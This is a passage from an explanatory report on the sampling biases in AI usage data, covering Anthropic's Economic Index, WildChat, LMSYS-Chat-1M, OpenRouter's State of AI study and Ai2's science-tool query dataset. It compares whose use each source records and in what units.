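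This calculation applies to the Economic Index itself. Appel and colleagues drew their API sample from customers who accounted for roughly half of Anthropic's first-party API use. Coding made up 44% of the sample, so its share of all first-party API use could be anywhere from about 22%, if the other customers did no coding, to about 72%, if they did only coding. The true figure is probably much closer to 44%, but that relies on a judgment that the other customers are similar.

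Comparing observed channels can help in choosing a reasonable multiple. Education was a little over three times as common on Claude.ai as on the API, and computer science was nearly three times as common in Claude Code as in chat. A limit of five looks generous for ordinary subjects. It is much less safe for misuse, because people who want to avoid detection can choose the channel that keeps the fewest records. A provider could test the assumption by running its misuse classifier on a channel it doesn't normally study and publishing only the ratio of the misuse rate there to the rate in a channel it does study.

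### Views from outside the provider

Public collections let researchers study AI use without depending on a provider's choice of channels, but each collection draws on a different kind of user. WildChat's free chatbot appealed to people who couldn't pay or preferred not to register, while many of the visitors recorded in LMSYS-Chat-1M may have been testing the models rather than doing a task they needed done. Neither collection includes companies' automated requests or sessions with modern coding agents.

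| Source | Whose use it records | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People who wanted a free chatbot | Conversations |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors trying out many models | Conversations |
| OpenRouter | Developers and users of apps that switch between models | Tokens |
| Claude.ai in the Economic Index | People on Anthropic's consumer plans | Conversations |
| API in the Economic Index | Customers who buy directly from Anthropic | Prompt-and-reply pairs |

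The company OpenRouter passes requests to many developers' models through a single API. In December 2025 it published *State of AI*, a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that covered more than 100 trillion tokens. The study is one of the few sources that compare use across competing providers, and it includes open-weight models when people reach them through OpenRouter. It leaves out companies that buy directly from a provider or a large cloud service, and models that people run on their own machines. OpenRouter's users are probably unusually willing to switch models and unusually sensitive to price.

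By late 2025, programming made up more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter. Among open-weight models, role-play and storytelling made up about half of the tokens. Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional use found romantic or sexual role-play in less than 0.1% of Claude.ai conversations. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how much keener one group of users is on role-play, because OpenRouter's category is much broader and its count is in tokens, which gives long stories more weight. Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit role-play also gives people who want it a reason to go elsewhere.

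Specialized datasets have a similar bias. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* describes more than 250,000 queries to the non-profit research institute's science tools. Ai2 released the full text of the queries, with records of which citations people clicked and which reports they returned to days later. Researchers can check every label against this text, which they can't do with Anthropic's or OpenAI's studies of scientists. But people who open a tool that answers with cited reports probably want to find or read papers, so the dataset is a poor guide to how much scientists use AI to analyse data.
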